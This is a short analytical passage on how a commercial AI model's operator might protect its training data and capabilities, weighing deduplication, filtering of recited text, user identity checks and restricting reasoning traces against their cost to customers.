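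A commercial assistant needs protection for both its training data and its capabilities, but not the same protection for every user or task. Removing duplicates from the training data and filtering out text recited from it have few drawbacks, so they make sense for any such product. Measures against copying are easiest to justify when the assistant has dangerous capabilities that no freely available model can match. In that case, the operator can check the identity of heavy users, look for accounts that act together and restrict reasoning traces on the most dangerous subjects. Hiding the reasoning of an assistant that mostly summarises meetings would inconvenience customers more than competitors, who could probably get similar capabilities from an open-weight model.
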